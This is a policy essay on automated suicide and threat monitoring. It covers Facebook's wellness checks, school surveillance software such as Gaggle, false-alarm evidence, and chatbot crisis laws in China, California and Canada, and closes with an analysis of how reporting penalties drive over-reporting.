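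Facebook counted more than 100 of these checks in the month before its announcement and over 1,000 by September 2018. In November 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people in the past year. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) put this at about ten a day, excluding cases that began with a report from another user. The September figure was probably out of date or based on a narrower definition. Otherwise, more than two-thirds of the year's checks would have taken place in roughly its last two months.

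At that rate, Facebook was sending emergency services to about 875 people a quarter over suicide risk. OpenAI has said it does not do this. The figure doesn't show how many people were in danger, how many went to hospital against their will or how many were glad of the visit. The New York Times examined four police reports on cases that began with a call from Facebook. According to Advisory Board (2019), the reports suggested that the programme did not always work as intended. In one case, an officer in Ohio took a woman to hospital for an assessment although she denied having suicidal thoughts.

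In 2019, the biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that Facebook was intervening in its users' health on a scale that few medical programmes reach, without publishing how accurate its predictions were or whether the interventions helped. A hospital that tried a new screening test on its patients would normally have to report both. Facebook had told The New York Times that it did not track the outcomes of its calls to police, for privacy reasons. Following people up does mean collecting more sensitive information about them, but Facebook could have asked the police forces for totals, such as how many visits found someone in danger, without receiving any names.

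Facebook left the European Union out of its suicide-screening system from the start. Fortune (2017) reported that the company cited "sensitivities", which an executive declined to discuss. The likely reason, according to VICE News, was that European privacy rules would have required express consent from each of Facebook's 250 million users there. *Here's why Facebook's suicide-screening tool is used in the US*, from Becker's Hospital Review, gives the same explanation under the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. In late 2020 the company introduced a limited version in Europe that could find harmful posts and make them less visible, but did not send them to reviewers who could call for help. European users therefore had more privacy but did not receive wellness checks. Researchers could have compared suicide trends in similar countries with and without the system, though 3,500 wellness checks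 spread across the world would probably be too few to show up in national statistics.

The company, now called Meta, still runs the system. In *Suicide prevention*, it says that it uses the technology "in many countries", without listing them, and that software also sorts reported posts so that reviewers see the most urgent first. Its reviewers still recommend calls to emergency services. Meta doesn't say there how many wellness checks took place or what their outcomes were, so it now tells the public less than it did in 2018. For conversations with its own AI, it says it trains the model to point people in crisis towards helplines and other support.

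### How schools monitor their pupils

Many American schools adopted monitoring software during the pandemic, when nearly every child received a school laptop or tablet. Roughly 1,500 districts use Gaggle to monitor about six million pupils, according to Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP). In 2021, more than 7,000 schools or districts used products from a competitor, GoGuardian, which had started out by blocking pornography. Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) reported that after a pupil at a school testing GoGuardian's filter died by suicide, an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented the death. The company's first attempt at this matched keywords and produced thousands of irrelevant alerts, so it added machine learning. Its current product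 for this purpose is called Beacon.

Gaggle's software scans what pupils write or search for on school devices at any hour, and in their school accounts on any device. This includes emails, documents and calendar entries. When the software detects possible self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer, who alerts the school if the matter might be serious. Gaggle phones school officials if the danger seems imminent, and may ask police to check on the pupil if nobody answers. The company describes its reviewers as trained safety professionals. A lawsuit by pupils in Lawrence, Kansas, alleges that Gaggle outsources the reviews to contractors, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

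School staff have a great advantage over OpenAI's reviewers because they know the child, or can find a teacher who does, and can talk to the pupil the same morning. Vancouver, Washington, is a best-case example. A counsellor there told Bryan and Lurye about receiving three or four Gaggle alerts a month, and said families often had no idea anything was wrong. The district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. Another counsellor valued even the milder alerts because they gave her a chance to meet pupils she didn't know.

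School monitoring software generated alerts about nearly 2,200 Vancouver pupils in a single year, about a tenth of the district's enrolment. At one arts school, the figure was about a quarter. Arts pupils may be unhappier than others, but they also write more short stories, which can trigger alerts. One arts pupil, Bryn Foster, had to go to the principal's office over a mildly violent scene in her story.

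### What the numbers from Lawrence show

Companies rarely disclose how often their alerts are wrong, so the best figure comes from records that the AP requested from the Lawrence school district. Gaggle had alerted officials there to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework.

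A little over a third of Gaggle's alerts were about something real. That is far better than Radar's reported 4%, and better than the 12% in the hypothetical example from the Raine case. But the comparison makes Gaggle look better than it should, because its reviewers were supposed to have removed false positives before the alerts reached Lawrence, and an alert could count as an issue without the pupil being in any danger. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If there were 50 of those among the 1,200 incidents, only about 4% of alerts concerned an emergency.

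Gaggle mistakenly suspected nudity in one photography class's work, and officials called the pupils in to explain. The software had already deleted the pictures from the pupils' accounts, so only pupils with copies could prove the mistake. It also flagged Natasha Torkzaban for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". She and other pupils sued the district in the summer of 2025, alleging unconstitutional surveillance. The district says it has since changed the settings to reduce false alerts, but nobody has reported how many real cases the new settings miss.

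The companies make much larger claims. According to the digital rights group EFF, Gaggle has told school districts that it saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023. This is very hard to believe. Roughly 2,000 school-age Americans die by suicide each year, and Gaggle covers about one pupil in nine, so one would expect some 1,300 suicides among its pupils over those six years. Gaggle claims to have prevented more than four times that many. Presumably the company counts serious alerts and assumes that many of those pupils would otherwise have died.

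The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports GoGuardian's claim that counties using Beacon have 26% lower youth suicide rates. Counties that buy such software may differ from others in wealth, access to doctors and much else. In Neosho, Missouri, which had averaged two pupil suicides a year, the company credits its work with reducing the number to zero. At that average, a year with no suicides would occur by chance about one time in seven. A longer period without suicides would be more persuasive, but schools often buy monitoring after an unusually bad period, and numbers tend to fall after such a period whatever the school does.

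Researchers at the think tank RAND reviewed the evidence, interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others, and presented their findings in an essay for Time, *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024). One superintendent told them that the software found pupils whom staff had not been worried about, which is its main benefit if it works. But the researchers found no study that had checked whether flagged pupils were really at risk, or counted the at-risk pupils the software missed. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the researchers, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't prevent suicides in a school without enough counsellors. Vancouver was paying $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about what one extra counsellor would have cost.

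### When an alert makes things worse

The RAND researchers found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to local law enforcement on weekends and holidays, because they have no staff available to read them. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law known as the Baker Act, or about one for every seven alerts, according to Lurye. The 988 crisis line sends help without consent on about 1% of its calls, but the two rates are hard to compare because many 988 callers are not suicidal, while Gaggle's alerts have already been filtered.

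Threats of violence can bring an even harsher response. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, which she had sent through a chat function tied to her school email, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her parents' lawsuit alleges that officers strip-searched her and that she couldn't speak to her parents until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment".

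Patterson has a point, since the software didn't arrest the girl or keep her in a cell. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. But the company sells alerts to schools bound by such laws, and it can foresee that some of those alerts will be passed to the police.

Other alerts have revealed pupils' sexuality or gender identity to adults. In the Vancouver documents, Bryan and Lurye found that the software had potentially outed at least six pupils to school officials after the pupils wrote about being gay, being transgender or struggling with their gender identity. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board dropped Gaggle in 2023. The problem may extend beyond these cases. *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey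 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that monitoring was revealing pupils' sexual orientation and gender identity without their consent.

The Durham alert may have been correct about self-harm, so a more accurate classifier might not have prevented the outing. Gay and transgender teenagers have higher rates of suicidal thoughts than their classmates, partly because of families like this student's, and when they write about their distress, they often give the reason in the same paragraph. A school could tell parents that their child is struggling without telling them why.

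Susan Enfield, former superintendent of the Highline district near Seattle, told Bryan and Lurye about a middle school pupil, possibly a victim of trafficking, who used the monitoring to get help. The pupil knew that a member of staff would read whatever Gaggle flagged, and wrote messages for that person to find. Such a channel only works for people who know it exists. Adam Raine, who wrote that he wanted somebody to find out, might have used one if ChatGPT had offered it.

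### A question to ChatGPT in a Florida classroom

On 26 September 2025, a 13-year-old at Southwestern Middle School in DeLand, Florida, allegedly asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. He was using a school device, and Gaggle flagged the question. According to The Western Journal's *Florida Boy, 13, Arrested from School*, the notification went to a sheriff's deputy on campus, who arrested him. The boy said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. The sheriff's office called the incident "Another ‘joke’ that created an emergency on campus", according to Muffett's *Florida student asks ChatGPT how to kill his friend*.

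The deputies had reasons to be nervous. Ten days earlier, they had charged an 11-year-old at the same school with a felony over a "kill list" written on his desk, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The day before that, they had arrested a 13-year-old at another local school who they said had sent other pupils a video of himself loading a gun. An officer who wrongly ignored the next alert would have struggled to explain that to parents. They were right to check on the boy at once, since a few minutes of questions would have done little harm if he was joking and might have saved a life if he wasn't. The arrest is harder to justify if he had no weapon and no plan, and the published accounts mention neither.

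The child's question named a victim and a setting. OpenAI used to look for a target, means and timing before referring a user to the police, and the child's joke included most of that in one line. OpenAI said Jesse Van Rootselaar, by contrast, had shown no credible and imminent planning. Specific wording is evidence of danger, but it is weak evidence when it comes from a single message with no history behind it.

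OpenAI's rules on privacy and referrals did not affect this boy's case, because the school's software read his question on the school's device. Anyone who uses ChatGPT on a school laptop may have two sets of reviewers with different thresholds. A teenager who knew that OpenAI promises not to show parents their conversations might never consider that a deputy at school could find out about them.

A chatbot made for schools checks with the pupil before alerting staff. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how Alongside's software screens everything a pupil types. If it detects a possible risk, the chatbot tells the pupil that it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly. A pupil who says yes chooses what is happening from a short list. In severe cases, the chatbot then asks about severity, gives a hotline number and works through a safety plan while the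 system alerts school staff. If the pupil says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours to check. The boy in DeLand would have had a chance to say that he was joking before any adult arrived. But a possible threat to a classmate, such as his question, would need a clinician's check much sooner than that.

### Writing that nobody was meant to read

| | Who chose the recipient | Whether the person watched knew | What anyone measured |
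|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | The recipient, by subscribing | No, unless they had heard of the app | A reported 4% of alerts genuine |
| Facebook | Facebook's reviewers | Only if they had read about it | Number of wellness checks, no outcomes |
| School software | The school or district | Often only vaguely | False alarms in a few districts, no follow-up of pupils |

None of the three let the person being watched choose who would be told. OpenAI's Trusted Contact does, and it warns the user before sending anything, which avoids Radar's worst mistake. This matters more for a chatbot than it did for Twitter, because someone who writes to ChatGPT has chosen a place where friends can't see what they write. Samaritans could at least argue that people who tweet expect readers, and some of them were probably hoping that a friend would notice.

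Chatbot companies also lack one of Facebook's best sources of information, the friends who comment on a post. These friends often know whether the author is joking, drunk or recently bereaved, and they can report the post themselves. Nobody comments on a chat, so a chatbot has to ask the user instead, as Alongside's does.

The school evidence is the closest match to private chatbot conversations, because much of what Gaggle scans was also not meant for an audience. The Vancouver documents included poems, an online diary and role-play with AI chatbots. People are franker in such writing, so it can reveal a crisis that a public post would not, but they also try out ideas, characters and moods that they would never act on. A chatbot company should expect a false alarm rate closer to Lawrence's than to whatever Facebook's was. The company's rate may be even higher, because officials in Lawrence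 knew the pupils and many of their homework assignments.

People also change what they write once they learn they are being monitored. When Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, Oklahoma, learned that her district used Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. The Vancouver counsellor said that pupils find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. A pupil with a phone can do that in seconds. These individual accounts can't show how common the reaction is, but they suggest that people who learn of the monitoring by accident, as Reiland's family did, react badly, while the pupil in Highline, who understood it, found a use for it.

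Schools also show why somebody other than the police must be on duty at night and at weekends. OpenAI aims to review a possible crisis within an hour, but that will help little if only an emergency dispatcher is available to respond. RAND recommended that districts limit police involvement and track outcomes and false positives, according to District Administration. A chatbot company could adopt the tracking more easily than the limit on police involvement. Lawrence's officials recorded whether each alert had been an issue, and anyone could ask for those records. Nobody can obtain OpenAI's figures that way, because it is not a public body.

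Storing flagged writing creates a risk of its own. When reporters asked the Vancouver school district what kinds of content Gaggle flagged, it accidentally sent them links to almost 3,500 pupils' documents, with names and without a password. These were more sensitive than ordinary school files because the software had selected them as the most sensitive. Gaggle now requires a login to view the screenshots, but only after 72 hours, so that staff who get an alert on their phones at night can open it quickly. OpenAI avoids this risk by leaving the conversation out of its notices.

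## Laws in China, California and Canada on who must act

Schools in Tennessee must report any threat of mass violence to the police. Few laws place a similar duty on chatbot companies. By December 2026, China required companion services to contact a relative or friend of a user in danger, and California required chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Canada's parliament was still studying a bill on chatbots, and British Columbia wanted companies to be required to report threats to the police.

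### China: contacting someone the user knows

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on 27 December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, the provider would have had to have a member of staff take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This was close to Holly Wilcox's idea of a crisis counsellor who joins the chat, although the draft did not require the member of staff to have any training.

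The regulator and four other government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026) includes the duty to contact someone but not the requirement that a human take over the conversation.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, in force July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
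| A person takes over the chat | Required if the user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm | Not required |
| The provider tells a guardian or emergency contact | Required | Required |
| Who must supply a contact when registering | Minors and older people | Every user |
| The provider reports dangerous users to the authorities | Required | Not required |
| Fines | None of the draft's own | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

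Under the final rules, if a user shows extreme mood swings, the chatbot must calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A major financial loss triggers the same duty, presumably because of scams. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the duty covers a user who has a plan but has not acted on it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets it as covering suicidal intent, which is the safer assumption for a provider.

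Regulators may have dropped the takeover requirement because of its cost. Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026. If 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning each week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, and each conversation took half an hour, Doubao would need about 6,500 people to handle them. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* had predicted that providers would find it extremely difficult to turn the draft's provisions into working systems.

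But the person taking over would also have been the best protection against false alarms, because they could have asked what the user meant before anyone contacted, say, the user's mother. The final rules still require the contact but not that check. A provider may still use human reviewers, but it could also comply by having software send a text message. Companion apps host a lot of role-play in which characters suffer and die, so their classifiers may well produce more false positives than ChatGPT's.

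The duty also covers only dangers to the user, so a user who planned to attack a school would not trigger a call to their family. However, Latham & Watkins point out that the new rules add to older ones, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require providers to report people who use a service for illegal activities. That covers much more than threats of violence, since some political speech is a crime in China.

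### How Chinese companies responded

The largest companies mostly complied by removing companions from their main apps. Tencent's Yuanbao shut down its user-made characters on 30 June, and Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would do the same around 15 July, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Some users had modelled characters on dead relatives and had about ten days to say goodbye. The Star's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reported that ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to a separate companion app. Anyone regulating companions to protect lonely people should consider how those people will feel when a companion is removed.

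Smaller companion apps kept running and began collecting emergency contacts. 钟 (2026) tried several in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* and found that apps including EVE and MoMood required adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number.

Compulsory enrolment solves the main problem with OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which is that few people may sign up. In the invented example where 5% of suicidal users had named someone, alerts reached a contact in time in about 2% of crises. If every user had named someone and the other figures stayed the same, alerts would arrive in time in 45% of crises. If a third of users gave a false number to get past the form, that would fall to 30%.

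Requiring users to name a contact also leads to worse choices. OpenAI explains the role to contacts and lets them decline, but the Chinese rules don't require the contact to agree or even to know. A user who has to name somebody before the app will open might enter the first number they remember, which could belong to a controlling partner. People who want to talk about a problem anonymously can't do so on apps covered by the Chinese rules.

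The provider must phone the contact, but sending them a transcript without the user's consent would probably be illegal. The rules bar providers from giving a user's conversations to a third party unless a law allows it or the user clearly agrees.

The largest gap is in which services the rules cover. They apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction and exclude question-answering, work and study tools. Sophie Rottenberg, Adam Raine and Allan Brooks all used a general-purpose assistant, and Raine started with geometry homework. Just Security notes that a study bot can become a friend, and that the rules offer no clear way to classify a product that is both. Rottenberg's "Harry" might count as emotional interaction, but a company that has removed its official companions has a good argument that the rest of its app is exempt.

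The fines are small for a company of ByteDance's size. The maximum, 200,000 yuan, applies when a violation endangers someone's life or health and harm results. Regulators can also stop a service altogether, which is a much bigger threat and helps explain why the companies acted so quickly. Cui Jingzi argued in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily in November 2026 that the protection of users' rights still needed more detail. No provider seems to have published how many emergency contacts it has called or how many of those calls were mistakes.

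### California: pointing the user to help

California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, and took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, along with certain video game characters and voice assistants.

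The definition in California's law depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its maker advertises it. ChatGPT can sustain a relationship, and people don't use it only for work, so it probably falls under the law, even though an analysis by the California Legislature contrasted general-use models like it with services marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI. If it does, California's law would cover Rottenberg's conversations more clearly than China's would.

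A company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that directs a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The company must also publish the protocol on its website, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. The law does not require human review or a message to anyone other than the user, such as a parent, a friend or the police.

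ChatGPT had already done much of this for Raine. If SB 243 had been in force, his family might have sued under it over what they allege ChatGPT told him about methods. They could not have used it to argue that OpenAI should have alerted them.

From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires companies to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The reports must describe the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and give the number of crisis notices the company issued in the previous calendar year. They must not include any information that identifies users.

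An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful figures. It would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to undergo regular independent audits, according to the California Legislature's analysis of that version. A count of notices alone doesn't show how many people saw them repeatedly and would need something other than another notice. Two million notices could mean that two million people each saw one, or that 20,000 people each saw 100, as Raine reportedly did.

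California's companion chatbot law lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an order to comply, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025). New York's similar law doesn't let injured people sue and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, according to Epstein Becker Green.

The right to sue gives companies a reason to show too many notices, since an unnecessary notice costs almost nothing compared with the $1,000 they could owe for missing one. This is tolerable, although people who constantly see the same notice may stop reading it, even when they need it.

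### Canada: a bill without a duty to call the police

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It would set up a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media platforms and chatbots. The bill covers chatbots that can "mimic human-like relationships", according to The Logic, and their makers would need protocols for intervening in a crisis. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reported that these protocols would cover violence as well as suicide and self-harm.

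As of 5 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. A House of Commons committee had one more day of public testimony to hear and would consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

Marc Miller, the minister responsible, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill to the committee. But British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, objected in June that the bill did not require AI companies to report violent content to police, which her government had asked for after the shooting (Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). The Government of British Columbia (2026) still supported passing the bill quickly, but said it would keep insisting on clear rules for "identifying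 and reporting credible threats of violence". A protocol for a violent user could mean calling the police or only sending a message that suggests counselling. Unless Parliament or the new regulator specifies which, a company could interpret C-34 as requiring little more than California does.

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told 620 CKRM that Canada could require companies to notify police of threats, but that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable". In 2021 the government proposed making social media platforms report some content to the police. Critics including the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, objected that this would make companies police their own users. The government's next bill, in 2024, left the idea out.

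Other researchers disagreed about whether to regulate chatbots through online safety law. Two weeks after the shooting, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged ministers to do so immediately. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* (Geist, 2026) opposed it. The 2024 bill dealt mainly with social media and exempted private messages, and a chat with ChatGPT is much more like a private message than a public post.

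Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, already lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then tell the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. This is more than OpenAI's published procedure offers, but an immediate letter could warn someone who is planning an attack. A separate exception lets a company skip this notice when it gives the police information about a crime that someone is about to commit. The dispute is therefore over whether companies should be required to report threats.

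Requiring companies to search conversations would raise a constitutional problem in Canada. The Canadian Charter protects people against unreasonable searches by the state, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists this among the rights the bill may affect. If a law forced OpenAI to search everyone's conversations on behalf of the police, a court might treat that as a search by the state. Canada's law on child abuse images online avoids this problem by requiring internet companies to report what they come across but not to look for it. US law has the same limit. A duty to report threats would probably need it too, although a company could then avoid the duty by looking less.

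### Matching the recipient to the mistake

The three approaches differ most in what happens when the software is wrong.

| | China | California | British Columbia's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since July 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not in the federal bill as introduced |
| Trigger | A clear danger to the user's life, or a major financial loss | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A credible threat of violence |
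| Who is told | Guardian or emergency contact | Only the user | Police |
| Penalty for failing to act | Fines, or an order to stop the service | Lawsuits, with at least $1,000 per violation | Not specified |
| Likely false alarm | A frightened relative, or an exposed secret | An unnecessary helpline number | A police visit to someone harmless |
| Likely miss | Users of general assistants, and threats to others | People who ignore the notice | People who never describe a plan |

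California can set a low threshold because false alarms there do little harm. China's threshold has to be higher, and the word "clearly" in its rules suggests that the drafters knew this. The threshold for telling the police should be the highest, so that the fewest people are reported. But the penalty in such a law may matter more than how the threshold is worded, because companies will decide doubtful cases by what they stand to lose from a mistake.

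### Why punishing only missed cases produces too many reports

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that a user will attack someone. If the company stays silent and the attack happens, it pays a fine, F. If it reports the user, it pays only the cost of preparing the report, k. A company that cares only about money will report whenever

p × F > k, or equivalently p > k/F.

A company that faced a $10 million fine for a missed attack and spent $100 on each report would report anyone with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking. That threshold is 100 times lower than in the Tumbler Ridge example, where a report was worthwhile at about 1 in 1,000. The company would set it so low because it is fined for missed attacks, while other people bear the burden of needless visits.

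The police would struggle to handle the volume of reports. If a chatbot had 10 million weekly users in Canada, its classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them each week, and the company cautiously forwarded every flag, the police would receive 10,000 false reports a week. Canada has about 71,000 police officers, so each would have about seven false reports to investigate a year.

A second penalty would correct this in theory. If the company also had to pay w for each wrong report, it would report when p > (k + w)/(F + w). Setting w at $10,000 would bring the threshold back to roughly 1 in 1,000. But nobody could administer this penalty fairly, because when a report leads the police to prevent an attack, nothing happens afterwards, so the report may look just like a false alarm.

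### The record of child abuse reporting

Laws on reporting child abuse are the longest-running test of this argument. Every US state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse. Nearly all states punish people who fail to report, and they protect people who make mistaken reports in good faith, so the incentives resemble those in the first formula.

As the formula predicts, most reports don't lead to a finding of abuse. In 2022, according to the US Children's Bureau, child protection agencies received reports about roughly 7.5 million children and identified about 559,000 of them, or one in 13, as victims of abuse or neglect. The other reports were not all false alarms, because agencies screened out about half of all reports without investigating, and failing to prove abuse doesn't mean it didn't happen. Patricia Kohl and colleagues (2009) found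 that children in unproven cases were about as likely to be reported again as children in proven ones.

Western Australia is a better test because researchers could compare the years before and after a new law. In 2009 the state began requiring doctors, nurses, teachers and police to report suspected sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and colleagues (2016) found that these professionals' reports rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, while confirmed cases rose from 160 to 327. About one report in four led to a confirmed case before the law, compared with only about one in 11 of the additional reports.

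These results support both sides. The law produced many more unconfirmed reports, but it also helped the authorities find twice as many abused children. One in 11 may be an excellent rate when a social worker makes careful enquiries, but a poor one when armed officers arrive at night. The professionals also knew the children, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI doesn't know the user.

Widening the duty to people with less knowledge seems to help less. Some US states require every adult, not just professionals, to report suspected child abuse. Grace Ho and colleagues (2017) found that these states did not confirm more cases of physical abuse per child than the others, and that their reports were less likely to be confirmed. States differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the wider duty failed, but it weakens the case for extending a similar duty to companies that have never met the people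 they report.

Too many reports can also hide the real ones. After the conviction of Jerry Sandusky, a football coach who had abused boys for years, Pennsylvania widened its reporting duties and raised the penalties for failing to report. The state's auditor general found that its abuse hotline failed to answer about 42,000 calls, or 22% of the total, in 2015, the first full year of the new rules. Understaffing was partly to blame, but a legislature that requires more reports should expect to pay for more staff to handle them.

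Reports from technology companies have had similar problems. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that of the 4,192 reports of suspected child abuse material that Ireland's police received through the US clearing house in 2020, only about a fifth contained such material. It also found that the police kept data on people they had cleared. These reports concerned images, which someone can check by looking at them, but a threat in a chat is harder to check because it may depend on what the writer intends to do later.

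If Canada adds a police-reporting duty to C-34, it could avoid much of this by penalising companies for bad review procedures instead of missed cases. The Digital Safety Commission could inspect a random sample of the conversations a company's reviewers had read, both reported and dismissed. It could then fine a company that repeatedly reported cases that fell short of the legal standard or dismissed cases that met it. A company that reviewed a case carefully and reasonably decided not to report it would not be fined, even if the user later attacked someone. Grieving families would find that hard to accept, but without this protection companies would have good reason to report almost everyone their software flags.
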